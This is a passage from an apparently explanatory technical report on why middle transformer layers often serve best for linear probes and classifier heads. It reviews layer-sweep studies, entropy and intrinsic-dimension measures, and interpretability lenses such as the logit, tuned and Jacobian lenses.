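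In Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies had two peaks, one in layers 12 to 16 and another in layers 25 to 33. Even the later peak ends at a relative depth of 0.41. A rule based on relative depth assumes that a model with more layers is a stretched version of a smaller one, and these results don't fit that assumption very well.

The best layers for detecting whether an answer is correct seem to be slightly past the middle. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions paired with each possible answer, recorded the activation at the final token, and scaled the activations to the same length. They computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers on fifty example questions. They used this difference as a vector of weights, like those of a linear probe, and took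 the answer with the highest weighted sum as the model's choice for a new question. A logistic regression trained on the same examples scored within about 2 points of this method.

Armstrong and colleagues tried only layers at nominal depths from 60% to 90%, and the best ones on school science questions were at 56% to 70%. (The 56% is layer 9 of a 16-layer model, the nearest layer below the 60% mark.) Their results show that layers around two-thirds of the way through beat later ones, but the researchers did not test whether those layers also beat ones at 40% or 50%.

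A validation set can also point to the wrong layer. In Armstrong and colleagues' smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, layer 9 did best on the validation questions and scored 44.7% on the test questions, but they also report 53.2% for the same method at layer 12. The validation set, a fifth of the data, was apparently too small to identify the better layer. The reported peaks for some of the other models also vary by 5 percentage points of depth between parts of the paper, so the range is a reasonable but imprecise guide to where to look.

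### Models of images

The middle-layer advantage is much less general in models of images. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of seven kinds of vision model on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. They used a head that learns how much weight to give each part of the picture. Results kept improving up to the last layer in six of the seven, including models that had learned from labelled photographs, from captions, and by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

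The exception was AIM, which learned to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. AIM did best at an intermediate layer, but its successor, AIMv2, which learned to predict text as well as image patches, did not. So we can't safely assume that every model trained to predict the next item has its best layer in the middle.

Studies disagree even for images. Odonnat and colleagues cite work that found intermediate layers best in vision models trained to match images with captions. In their own experiments, which covered 15 vision models and 18 image datasets, the best place to attach a classifier was most often in the last layer, but usually inside its feedforward network rather than in the residual stream. On Quick, Draw!, a collection of doodles, earlier layers did better than the last.

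The doodles are unlike the photographs that make up most of the training data, and results on other unfamiliar images seem to follow the same pattern. Odonnat and colleagues trained heads on ordinary small photographs and tested them on versions damaged by blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. The best layer came earlier as the damage got worse. They also compared a model before and after fine-tuning on the images it had to classify. When those images were very different from the original training data, an intermediate layer did best before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

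The damaged photographs are an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a head is trained on and the data it is used on. If text models behave the same way, a sweep on clean validation texts will tend to pick a layer that is too late for messier texts. This needs testing, but the possibility is a good reason to include some unusual texts in the validation set. If the head will run on posts from next year, the validation posts should at least be newer than the training posts.

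### Combining layers

A head can read several layers at once, most simply by joining their vectors end to end. With all 32 layers of the running example, a linear probe would have 131,072 weights. With 10,000 training posts, it could fit the training labels perfectly and still do badly on new posts, unless the penalty on large weights were strong. Joining only two layers gives 8,192 weights, which makes this overfitting much easier to control.

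Another option is to let training choose a weighted average of the layers,

x = a(1)·h(1) + a(2)·h(2) + … + a(32)·h(32),

and give x to the head. This adds only 32 parameters, but it is quite restrictive. What layer 10 added is part of h(10), h(11) and every later vector, so its total weight in x is a(10) + a(11) + … + a(32). If the weights are all positive, as they are in a true average, this total can only fall with depth. The average can turn down what the late layers added, but it can't turn down the early layers while keeping the middle ones. A head that reads layers 8 and 16 separately has no such problem. It can use the difference h(16) − h(8), which is exactly what layers 9 to 16 added.

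One can also train a separate head on each of several layers and average their scores, which makes the result depend less on which layer happened to score best in the sweep. With linear heads, this combines entries from different layers only as a weighted sum, but a linear probe can't do more than that anyway.

Batra and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, called Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), to find a few layers that complement each other. It starts with a sample of the training data and fits a ridge probe to each layer. If X contains the activations for all the texts in the sample, one row per text, and Y contains their labels, the weights are

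W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The formula gives the best weights directly, so there is no need for gradient descent.

LOES picks the first layer mainly by how well its probe fits the labels. It then picks a second layer that best predicts the remaining error. If a post has the label 1 and the first probe predicts 0.7, the error is 0.3. Before fitting this error, LOES removes from each other layer's activations whatever the chosen layer can already predict. A layer that mostly repeats the first therefore scores poorly, even if it would have been a good choice by itself. LOES repeats these steps until it has chosen as many layers as the user asked for.

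The LOES score also depends on the geometry of the activations. It favours layers whose activations vary about equally in all directions, because probes on them are more stable, and it penalizes layers that are very similar to those already chosen. For classification, it also favours layers where the average activations of different classes form large triangles. This last term needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to a binary classifier head.

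Oddly, after choosing a layer, LOES fits a new probe from that layer to the full labels, not to the remainder, and adds its prediction to the previous total. If the label is 1 and the first two layers predict 0.7 and 0.8, the total is 1.5 and the remainder is −0.5, although both predictions were fairly good. LOES then chooses a third layer partly by how well it corrects this double counting. Batra and colleagues say they fit the full labels on purpose, so that the final probe can work with unmodified activations. A simple two-layer head avoids the problem because LOES chooses the second layer before adding its prediction.

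Batra and colleagues report that LOES consistently beat standard baselines across several kinds of data, with larger gains in deeper models. According to the plain-language summary of *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, it helped most for languages with little training data, such as Hindi, Arabic and Urdu. The usual baselines are the last layer and a weighted average of all the layers. For someone who has already done a sweep, a head on the best single layer is a better baseline. A second layer is only worth adding if the two together beat that head on validation data.

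### Which layers to try first

If there is only time to try one layer, a good first choice for an abstract property of a text is the layer at a relative depth of about 0.6, which is layer 19 in a model with 32 layers. This is within the 50% to 70% range for the normalized copies and close to the best layers for correctness. It's somewhat later than "right in the middle", but the differences between layers this close together are usually small.

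With a little more time, you can try depths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 along with the last layer. In the running example, these are layers 6, 13, 16, 19, 22 and 32. Including the early layer and the last layer lets you check whether the property peaks in between. Picking the best of six layers also inflates the winning score less than picking the best of 32. If the layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of six scores 1.27 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.07 for the best of 32. At the winning depth, it's then worth trying the normalized copy as well as the residual stream.

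When several layers work about equally well, using the earliest can save computation. A base model that runs only to supply the head can stop at the layer the head reads, and stopping at layer 19 of 32 saves about 40% of the computation. If the model is already answering a user, it will compute every layer anyway, so an earlier layer saves nothing.

The rule is most likely to fail when one word determines the property and the head reads that word. The best layer may then be in the first quarter of the model. If the head reads only the final token and the evidence is far back in the text, a later layer may do better. The last layer is a strong candidate if the base model was fine-tuned to predict the same property, or if it was trained on something other than next-token prediction, as most vision models were. In very large models, it's safer to include more early layers in the sweep. Bogdan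 found two peaks for short texts in the 80-layer Llama model, both in the first 33 layers, so a head at a depth of 0.6 would have missed them by at least 15 layers.

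## Why the middle layers do well

An explanation has to cover both the rise in scores towards the middle layers and the fall after them. Let Y be a text's label, such as whether a post did well, and let H(ℓ) be all of the text's activations at layer ℓ taken together. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about Y. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

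I(Y; H(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(ℓ)).

This theorem lies behind Alain and Bengio's puzzle about why probes do so badly on raw pixels.

They answer that deeper layers make information easier to use, which also explains part of the rise in performance towards the middle layers. Attention explains the rest by bringing information to the token that the classifier head reads.

The fall after the middle layers is harder to explain. The inequality allows a layer to lose information, but complete loss requires the layer to give identical activations for texts with different labels. That is unlikely with thousands of entries per token, although rounding can erase small differences. More probably, the information is still in the layer, but a small head can't learn to extract it with the available training data, or it has become weaker at the token the head reads.

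### How information becomes hard to reach

In an invented example, each activation has only two entries. The first is 1 if a reviewer likes a film and −1 if not. The second is −1 if the text so far ends in "not" and 1 otherwise. A reviewer who likes the film will continue "The film was" with "great", but "The film was not" with "dull". Whether the next word is favourable therefore depends on the product of the two entries. Suppose a late layer replaces the first entry with that product.

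| Text so far | Reviewer | Middle layer | Next word | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was | likes it | (1, 1) | great | (1, 1) |
| The film was not | likes it | (1, −1) | dull | (−1, −1) |
| The film was | dislikes it | (−1, 1) | dull | (−1, 1) |
| The film was not | dislikes it | (−1, −1) | great | (1, −1) |

In the middle layer, the first entry gives the reviewer's opinion, so a linear probe can classify all four texts correctly. The late layer still contains this information, since multiplying its two entries gives the opinion, but a linear probe on those entries can classify at most three of the four texts correctly. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression does even worse, because its loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which gives every text a probability of 50%.

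The change makes the next word easier to predict. No weighted sum of the middle layer's entries could separate "great" from "dull", but the first entry of the late layer is enough to separate them. Because the language-modelling head is linear, the model has to make the next word linearly accessible by the last layer, and here that makes the reviewer's opinion less accessible.

A real model's vectors have thousands of entries, so some can encode the opinion while others are used to compute the next word. We should therefore expect a partial decline more often than a complete one. If the late layers also add a lot of variation unrelated to opinion, a head will need more labelled texts to learn to ignore it.

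### Early, middle and late layers

The most common explanation for the middle-layer advantage generalizes this example. It has three steps.

Before the first layer, a token's vector contains little more than the token's identity. The early layers combine pieces of words and bring in context from earlier tokens. One token's vector can't represent a property that depends on several words until attention has brought in information from those words.

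The last layer has to produce an activation from which a linear classifier can predict the next token. Training doesn't directly reward that layer for keeping anything else accessible. An abstract property stays accessible there if it helps predict the next token or if the late layers happen to preserve it.

The middle layers have collected the context but have done less to turn it into one prediction. They also serve a second purpose, because a token's representation both helps predict that token's output and supplies information for building the representations of other tokens, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) point out in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*.

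The last layer's activation at a token can't do the second job, because it affects only the very next prediction. In the running example of 32 layers, a token's activation at layer 16 can affect later tokens through attention in layers 17 to 32, while its activation at layer 31 can do so only through layer 32. A reviewer's opinion may help predict words fifty tokens later, so errors on those words can train the middle layers, but not the last layer, to keep it.

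This explanation predicts that classifier accuracy rises and then falls with depth, but not that it peaks at exactly half depth. The peak should come earlier for properties that need little context, which fits Bogdan's result that features of single objects were easiest to read in the first quarter of a model.

### Changing the training objective

If the training objective causes the late decline, changing the objective should change the decline. Voita and colleagues trained the same transformer design on the same text with three different objectives. One model learned to predict the next word, and another learned to fill in hidden or altered words, as BERT does. The third learned to translate, and for this one they examined the encoder, which processes the original sentence before a separate decoder writes the translation.

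Voita and colleagues then estimated the amount of information about the word at each position in that token's vector. The vectors had 512 entries, too many for a direct estimate, so the researchers grouped the vectors from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces into 10,000 clusters. They then measured how much information a vector's cluster gave about the word.

In the next-word model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer while information about the next word rose. In the fill-in model, information about the current word fell at first but recovered in the top two layers, where the model must predict the word. The translation encoder lost much less of this information. Changing the training objective produced far larger differences than training the same model twice from different random starting weights.

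These measurements concern the identity of words, so they don't show directly what happens to sentiment or humour. Voita and colleagues also warn that it is hard to estimate mutual information in so many dimensions from a finite sample. They cite earlier work by Blevins and colleagues (2018) that is closer to the question here. Blevins and colleagues found that probes for phrase structure improved up to a certain layer of a recurrent language model and then got worse, but kept improving up to the top layer of a translation encoder.

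That is what one would expect if the decline comes from having to predict a word, since the decoder makes that prediction rather than the encoder's top layer. The same difference may explain why AIM, the image model that predicts the next patch, did best at an intermediate layer while AIMv2 did not. AIMv2's image layers pass their output to a separate decoder that makes the predictions. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible reading.

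*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer comparison of two linear classifiers on the same layers. Linear probes trained on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, did best at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75 and got worse after that. The researchers also applied each model's own language-modelling head to the intermediate layers. In the larger models, its accuracy stayed roughly flat until a depth of 0.4 to 0.6, then rose sharply through the late layers.

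Training fits the language-modelling head only to the last layer's activations, which partly explains the second result. But it doesn't explain why newly trained probes got worse in the same layers where the language-modelling head got better. A trade-off between the two, as in the invented example, would explain both.

The explanation also fits results from fine-tuning. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on unfamiliar images, the best layer for a classifier head moved from the middle to the end. Fine-tuning trained the model's late layers to produce the same labels that the heads predicted.

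### Entropy and the mid-depth dip

Skean and colleagues look for an explanation in the geometry of the activations. They propose that the middle layers compress a text, filtering out low-level detail and keeping what matters, and they measure this compression with *matrix-based entropy*.

To compute it for one text at one layer, put the token vectors in the rows of a matrix. Find the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the direction perpendicular to it with the next largest, and so on. (These totals are the squared singular values of the matrix, which are also the eigenvalues of the matrix times its transpose.) Dividing each by their sum gives shares p(1), p(2), …, and the entropy is

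H = −Σ p(j) ln p(j).

For example, if the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes 0.030 and each of the others contributes 0.046, so H is 0.17 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Four equal shares of 0.25 give H = ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of directions, which is 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

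In Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found a strong dip in this entropy near the middle layers, where the model's vectors also did well on their benchmark. In Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips, and the dip grew during training. In a July 2025 conference talk, Skean and colleagues put the connection into a slide title, "Low Entropy = High Performance in Autoregressive Transformers". (*Autoregressive* models predict each item from the ones before it.)

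Entropy and task scores were strongly correlated across Pythia-410M's 24 layers. But this compares two smooth curves from one model, and anything that changes most near the middle will correlate strongly with scores that peak there, whether or not it affects them.

### One very long vector

A single long token vector can produce the first set of shares above. If a text's token vectors are all perpendicular, the shares are their squared lengths divided by the total. Four such vectors with lengths 9.85, 1, 1 and 1 have squared lengths of about 97, 1, 1 and 1, which gives shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The long vector lowers the entropy even though all four vectors are perpendicular.

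Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that this is the main cause of the dip in the models they studied. In many language models, the vector for the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Researchers call these extreme values *massive activations*. Let M be the first vector's squared length, R the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths, and α the share of R that lies along the first vector's direction. Then the largest squared singular value satisfies

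σ(1)² ≥ M + αR.

The proof uses the fact that no direction has a larger total than σ(1)². The first vector's direction has a total of M + αR, so the first share is at least (M + αR) / (M + R), which limits the entropy.

Suppose a text has 500 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Even if α is zero, the first share is at least 0.95 and the entropy can't exceed 0.49 nats, whereas the maximum for 500 tokens would otherwise be 6.2 nats. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the limit is 0.007 nats. These limits hold whatever the other 499 vectors contain.

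In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feedforward network adds to the first token. The massive activation then did not form, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This intervention is much better evidence than a correlation that the massive activation causes the dip in entropy.

The same intervention also removed the model's *attention sinks*, attention heads that put most of their weight on the first token. A head's weights have to sum to one, so it must put the weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add to a token. The first token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, so putting the weight there practically turns the head off. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that sinks stop the middle layers from mixing tokens too much. They divide a model into three phases: mixing in about the first 20%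 of its depth, compression up to about 85%, and refinement for predicting the next token after that.

Skean and colleagues saw a strong dip in the residual stream but only mild compression in the normalized inputs and outputs of its components. Massive activations also explain this difference, because one token can no longer dominate after normalization.

This makes the dip much less interesting for someone training a head. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's activation at a given layer is the same in every text, because it can't depend on later tokens. That activation largely determines the entropy, but it contains no information about any label, and a head on the final token doesn't take it as input.

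A head that averages the tokens does include the start marker, which can make the average depend heavily on the post's length. The marker's vector contributes its magnitude divided by the number of tokens, so it counts ten times as much in a 50-token post as in a 500-token post. It is safer to leave the marker out, as Odonnat and colleagues did.

### Intrinsic dimension

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports that another measure of geometry, the *intrinsic dimension* of activations, peaks in the intermediate layers. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations vary locally. A curved thread in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although locating any point on it in the room takes three coordinates.

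The estimate uses distances between neighbours. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so the distance must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to include twice as many neighbours. If that factor is 1.41, d is 2, and if it is 1.035, d is about 20. The researchers used a statistical version of this calculation and checked that the results were stable over a range of neighbourhood sizes.

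In one study, 20-token passages from three large text collections were run through five models with 32 layers each, and the final token's vector was recorded at every layer. The vectors had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, it rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak near the end, which was lower than the first in all but one model.

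The peak in dimension seems to come from processing language. It didn't appear in untrained models, and the dimension stayed low when the researchers shuffled the words. In the layers around the peak, small classifiers became worse at recovering a passage's length or whether it contained a particular word, but became good at detecting swapped words, replaced words that made a sentence incoherent, and clauses in the wrong order. In later layers, they tended to get better again at identifying particular words, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the model preparing to predict the next token.

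The middle layers can show both a peak in dimension and a dip in entropy because the two studies measured different vectors. Skean and colleagues, like Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, measured entropy across all the tokens within one text, including the first token, whose vector is very long. Cheng and colleagues measured dimension across the final tokens of thousands of texts, so their data didn't include the first token.

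The two measures could differ even on the same vectors. Adding the same very long vector to every activation would push the entropy close to zero, because nearly all the squared length would lie in that vector's direction. But it wouldn't change the distance between any two activations, so the intrinsic dimension would stay the same.

Cheng and colleagues also trained linear heads for sentiment and toxicity. The heads' accuracy was highest during the dimension peak and declined little in later layers, so the main result for these properties is that the early layers are worse. The small late decline fits the half-point difference Odonnat and colleagues found between 60% depth and the last layer. It also fits the training-objective explanation, because whether a text is favourable or abusive helps predict its next word and is therefore still useful information in the late layers.

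### Does compression help a head?

There is a good reason to think that some kinds of compression would help. Consider a linear head like the one Armstrong and colleagues used, whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Suppose that activations vary independently in d directions with a standard deviation of 1, that the two class averages are a distance D apart, and that we have n training texts per class. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the head's accuracy on new texts is approximately

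Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 2d/n))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The term 2d/n comes from errors in estimating the averages, and every direction adds its own error. Here is the accuracy when D = 2.

| Directions of variation | 100 texts per class | Unlimited texts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 84% |
| 400 | 72% | 84% |
| 4,000 | 59% | 84% |

All three cases contain equally good information about the label, but with few training texts, a layer that has removed irrelevant variation can give a much better head. The advantage should shrink as the labelled data grows, and a layer sweep with training samples of different sizes could test this.

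But the compression that helps here reduces how much *different texts* vary, while the entropy dip measures variation among the tokens of one text. A long first vector that is identical in every text doesn't reduce d at all. Low entropy could still occur together with useful compression across texts, so it makes sense to check whether the models and layers with low entropy are the ones that do well.

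Skean and colleagues' results suggest that intermediate layers can do well without a dip in entropy. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, which they attribute to its access to all the tokens at once, and Mamba's was fairly flat. Both models still did better on the benchmark with intermediate layers than with the last one. The training-objective explanation accounts for these cases more easily, since BERT's last layers have to predict masked words and Mamba's have to predict the next word.

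Low entropy isn't enough to make a layer useful either. In Llama 3 8B, almost every layer has a very long first vector, and the entropy drops at the start. If low entropy were enough, the second layer would be about as useful as the sixteenth. But across the decoder-only models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested on embedding benchmarks, the middle layers beat the early and late ones by 10% to 20%.

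Some other evidence points the same way:

- Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 with two LLM2Vec versions of it. One had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower.
- *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) used Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Its preferred layer was layer 10, just before a sharp compression at layer 11. That choice rested partly on geometry and numerical stability, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of accuracies.
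- *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) chose layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for a large one to check. For that purpose it looked for *high* entropy past the middle. The highest values were around layer 27 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 28 in Qwen3 4B.

In all nine models, Odonnat and colleagues' heads did better on the normalized copy of the residual stream, where the dip should be weaker. This is another reason to doubt that the dip causes the middle-layer advantage. A more direct test would be to remove the massive activations, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did, and repeat the layer sweep. If the middle-layer advantage remained, the dip could hardly be the cause. The test would have to include a check that the model still worked well, since removing the massive activations also eliminates its attention sinks.

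Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether meaning becomes accessible when activations expand into more dimensions or when they contract into fewer. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found crucial semantic information where dimensionality dips to a low point. Valeriani and colleagues averaged each sequence's tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, while Cheng and colleagues used final tokens and trained classifiers. The difference in classifiers could matter a lot, because a nearest-neighbour classifier benefits more than a trained head does when irrelevant directions disappear.

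### A theory without a peak in the middle

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) presents a theory that makes a prediction that seems to conflict with all of this. The theory concerns how a network comes to represent a concept by the same direction in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham call this *abstraction*, a narrower meaning than "abstract property" has in this report.

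Take favourable and unfavourable reviews of films and restaurants. Let u(film) be the average activation for favourable film reviews minus the average for unfavourable ones, and define u(restaurant) in the same way. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them,

α = u(film)·u(restaurant) / (|u(film)| |u(restaurant)|).

(This α is unrelated to the one in the bound on singular values.) If α is 1, favourable and unfavourable reviews differ in the same direction for films and restaurants.

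The score matters when a head has to work on a new topic. Suppose we use u(film) as the head's weights, test it on restaurant reviews, and place the threshold midway between the two restaurant averages. Under mild assumptions, the error rate is about

Φ(−α |u(restaurant)| / 2σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's scores within each class of restaurant reviews. If |u(restaurant)| / 2σ is 1.5, the error is 7% when α is 1, 23% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is 0.

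Yang and colleagues solved the training process exactly for a network of linear layers. If α(0) is the score in the input data and α(L) the score in the last of L layers, then layer ℓ has

arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) arctanh α(0) + (ℓ/L) arctanh α(L).

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. On that scale, the score changes by the same amount in each layer, so it never peaks between the first and last layers. For example, a score that starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.8 is 0.34 a quarter of the way through, 0.54 at the middle and 0.69 at three quarters.

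Whether abstraction rises or falls across the layers depends on the training targets. In a deep network, the last layer's abstraction score ends up close to that of the targets. If the targets are more abstract than the inputs, abstraction rises all the way to the last layer, as Yang and colleagues found in small image networks and in DINOv3, a large vision model. In most vision models, the best layers for classification are also near the end.

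Next-token targets may be much less abstract. A favourable film review might continue with "gripping" and a favourable restaurant review with "delicious". As targets, these different tokens are perpendicular, and only shared words such as "great" make the two contexts more alike. Yang and colleagues note that next-token targets can be noisy in this sense. If the targets are less abstract than the inputs, the formula predicts a steady fall with depth.

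The theory allows for a last layer that does badly, but not for a middle layer that does better than both the first and the last. The conflict with the language-model results is smaller than it looks. The theory's linear layers have no attention and all scale a given concept by the same factor, so they can't first collect context and later turn it into a prediction. The theory also concerns the angle between two concept directions, while most layer sweeps measure accuracy on texts similar to the training texts. Accuracy on film reviews could peak in the middle layers while the angle between the film and restaurant directions kept shrinking until the last layer.

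Yang and colleagues' experiment on a language model doesn't settle this, because it measured only the final residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B. It tested a different prediction, that a network's nonlinear functions weaken abstraction. They replaced the nonlinear function in the feedforward network just before the measured activations with the identity function. This raised the abstraction score for all 18 bilingual concepts, each based on 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Linear probes generalized at least as well for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

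Anyone with labelled texts from two topics can test the layer-by-layer prediction. Computing α requires four average activations per layer, and the same texts can serve to train a head on one topic and test it on the other. If the score keeps rising after ordinary accuracy has peaked, a head intended for new topics may do better on a later layer than on the one chosen from a sweep within one topic.

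## What interpretability research finds in the middle layers

Layer sweeps show where a trained head does well, but a head can detect only the property in its labels. Interpretability researchers also study these layers by translating activations into words, splitting them into parts without labels, or changing them to see how the model's output changes. If these methods also find abstract content near the middle, the middle-layer advantage is less likely to be a side effect of how people train small classifiers.

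### Reading a layer as words

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist published in 2020, treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. If U is the matrix in the language-modelling head, the lens computes

softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ))),

where norm is the model's final normalization step. This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the top few tokens serve as a rough translation of the activation. It works because each layer adds to a running total, so a direction often keeps its meaning for many layers.

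In GPT-2, the logit lens often showed the model's final prediction among the top candidates at the middle layers, and the later layers mostly determined the order of those candidates. The lens therefore found early guesses at the next token, rather than abstract content that would help a head predict sentiment or engagement.

But a middle layer can hold a lot of information that the logit lens can't decode. Suppose activations have two entries, and the language-modelling head uses the first to score "great" and the second to score "dull". A middle layer stores a favourable opinion as (0, 1) and an unfavourable one as (1, 0), and the later layers swap the two entries. On a favourable review, the logit lens decodes the middle layer as "dull". A linear probe with weights (−1, 1) classifies every review correctly, because it learns what each direction represents at that layer.

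The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) tries to correct for such changes. For each layer it learns a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector c(ℓ), and computes

softmax(U · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + c(ℓ))).

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which is a drawback for studying the earlier steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the logit lens on a prompt that required the model to get from "Mars" to the answer "red". The tuned lens already gave "red" at 38% of the model's depth and ranked "Mars" lower. The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" before 58% depth, but showed both words in later layers.

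In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens almost entirely because of c(ℓ), a term that is the same for every text. A good tuned-lens score in an early layer may therefore reflect only how common some tokens are.

No correction of this kind lets either lens show information that nothing later turns into a word. If a third entry stored such information, for example whether people would reblog the text, a probe could read it, but neither lens would show it.

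### One meaning in several languages

Words for the same thing are spelled differently in different languages, so a feature that responds to all of them must depend on meaning. This is a narrow sense of "abstract", but it's easy to test.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models during tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer became more probable than the Chinese one, and the Chinese word overtook it only in later layers. The experiment didn't change the layers' activations, so it couldn't show whether the English-like stage helped produce the answer.

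Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) added interventions. The researchers approximated the feedforward networks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a larger set of features, most of which are zero at any one token, and traced how the features affected each other. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active, along with features for the language of the answer. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model give a synonym instead in all three languages. Translations of the same passage shared more features in the middle layers than in layers near the input or output.

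Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, expresses reservations about this kind of evidence in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He notes that English tokens may have longer vectors in the language-modelling head. Their scores would then vary more and reach the top of a ranking more often, whatever language the model uses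 internally. The same objection applies to the Llama 2 results, but it is weaker against the finding about shared features, which doesn't depend on ranking a vocabulary.

### Deleting and swapping layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tests layers by removing them. Deleting a layer means leaving out what it adds to the residual stream. Swapping means running two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. If the layers add f and g, the normal result is

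h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)),

and the swapped result is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

These are nearly equal if neither layer depends much on what the other has just added.

Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy after such changes. Deleting the first layer did far more damage than deleting one in the middle. Based on these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed that the models work in four stages. The earliest layers combine pieces of words, and the next group builds features from context. From about halfway, layers increasingly promote candidates for the next token. The last few layers sharpen the prediction, partly by lowering the scores of wrong candidates.

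This order fits well with the training-objective explanation, in which layers collect context before they turn it into a prediction. The deletions and swaps are weaker evidence about what the layers contain. A model may keep working without a middle layer because neighbouring layers do similar work on abstract features, or because each layer does little. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

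### Features from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few directions chosen out of a large set. It computes a strength for each feature,

f = ReLU(Ex + e),

where E and e are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …,

where each d is a learned direction. In the simplest version, training minimizes

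|x − x̂|² + λ(f(1) + f(2) + …),

so the second term pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers work out what a feature responds to afterwards, usually by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, in part because the team expected to find abstract features there. They found features for specific subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that responded to text in different languages and to pictures. Starting in the middle was sensible, since training an autoencoder on every layer takes much more compute. But the team examined only one layer, so their results don't show that other layers have fewer abstract features.

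Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) makes it easier to compare layers, because it provides autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Comparison is still difficult because autoencoders with the same number of features may describe one layer in finer detail than another. The number of abstract features found in a layer therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

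### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed their own lens to find out what an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. They change one token's activation at layer ℓ by a tiny amount and measure the effect on the model's final vectors for that token and all later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian lists how much each entry of the final vector changes for each entry of the activation. The lens uses its average,

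J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t,

over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, and computes

softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h(ℓ))).

In the two-entry example, J swaps the entries, so (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and the lens correctly outputs "great". Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens comes from the model's own local behaviour, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, whereas the tuned lens learns to predict the output.

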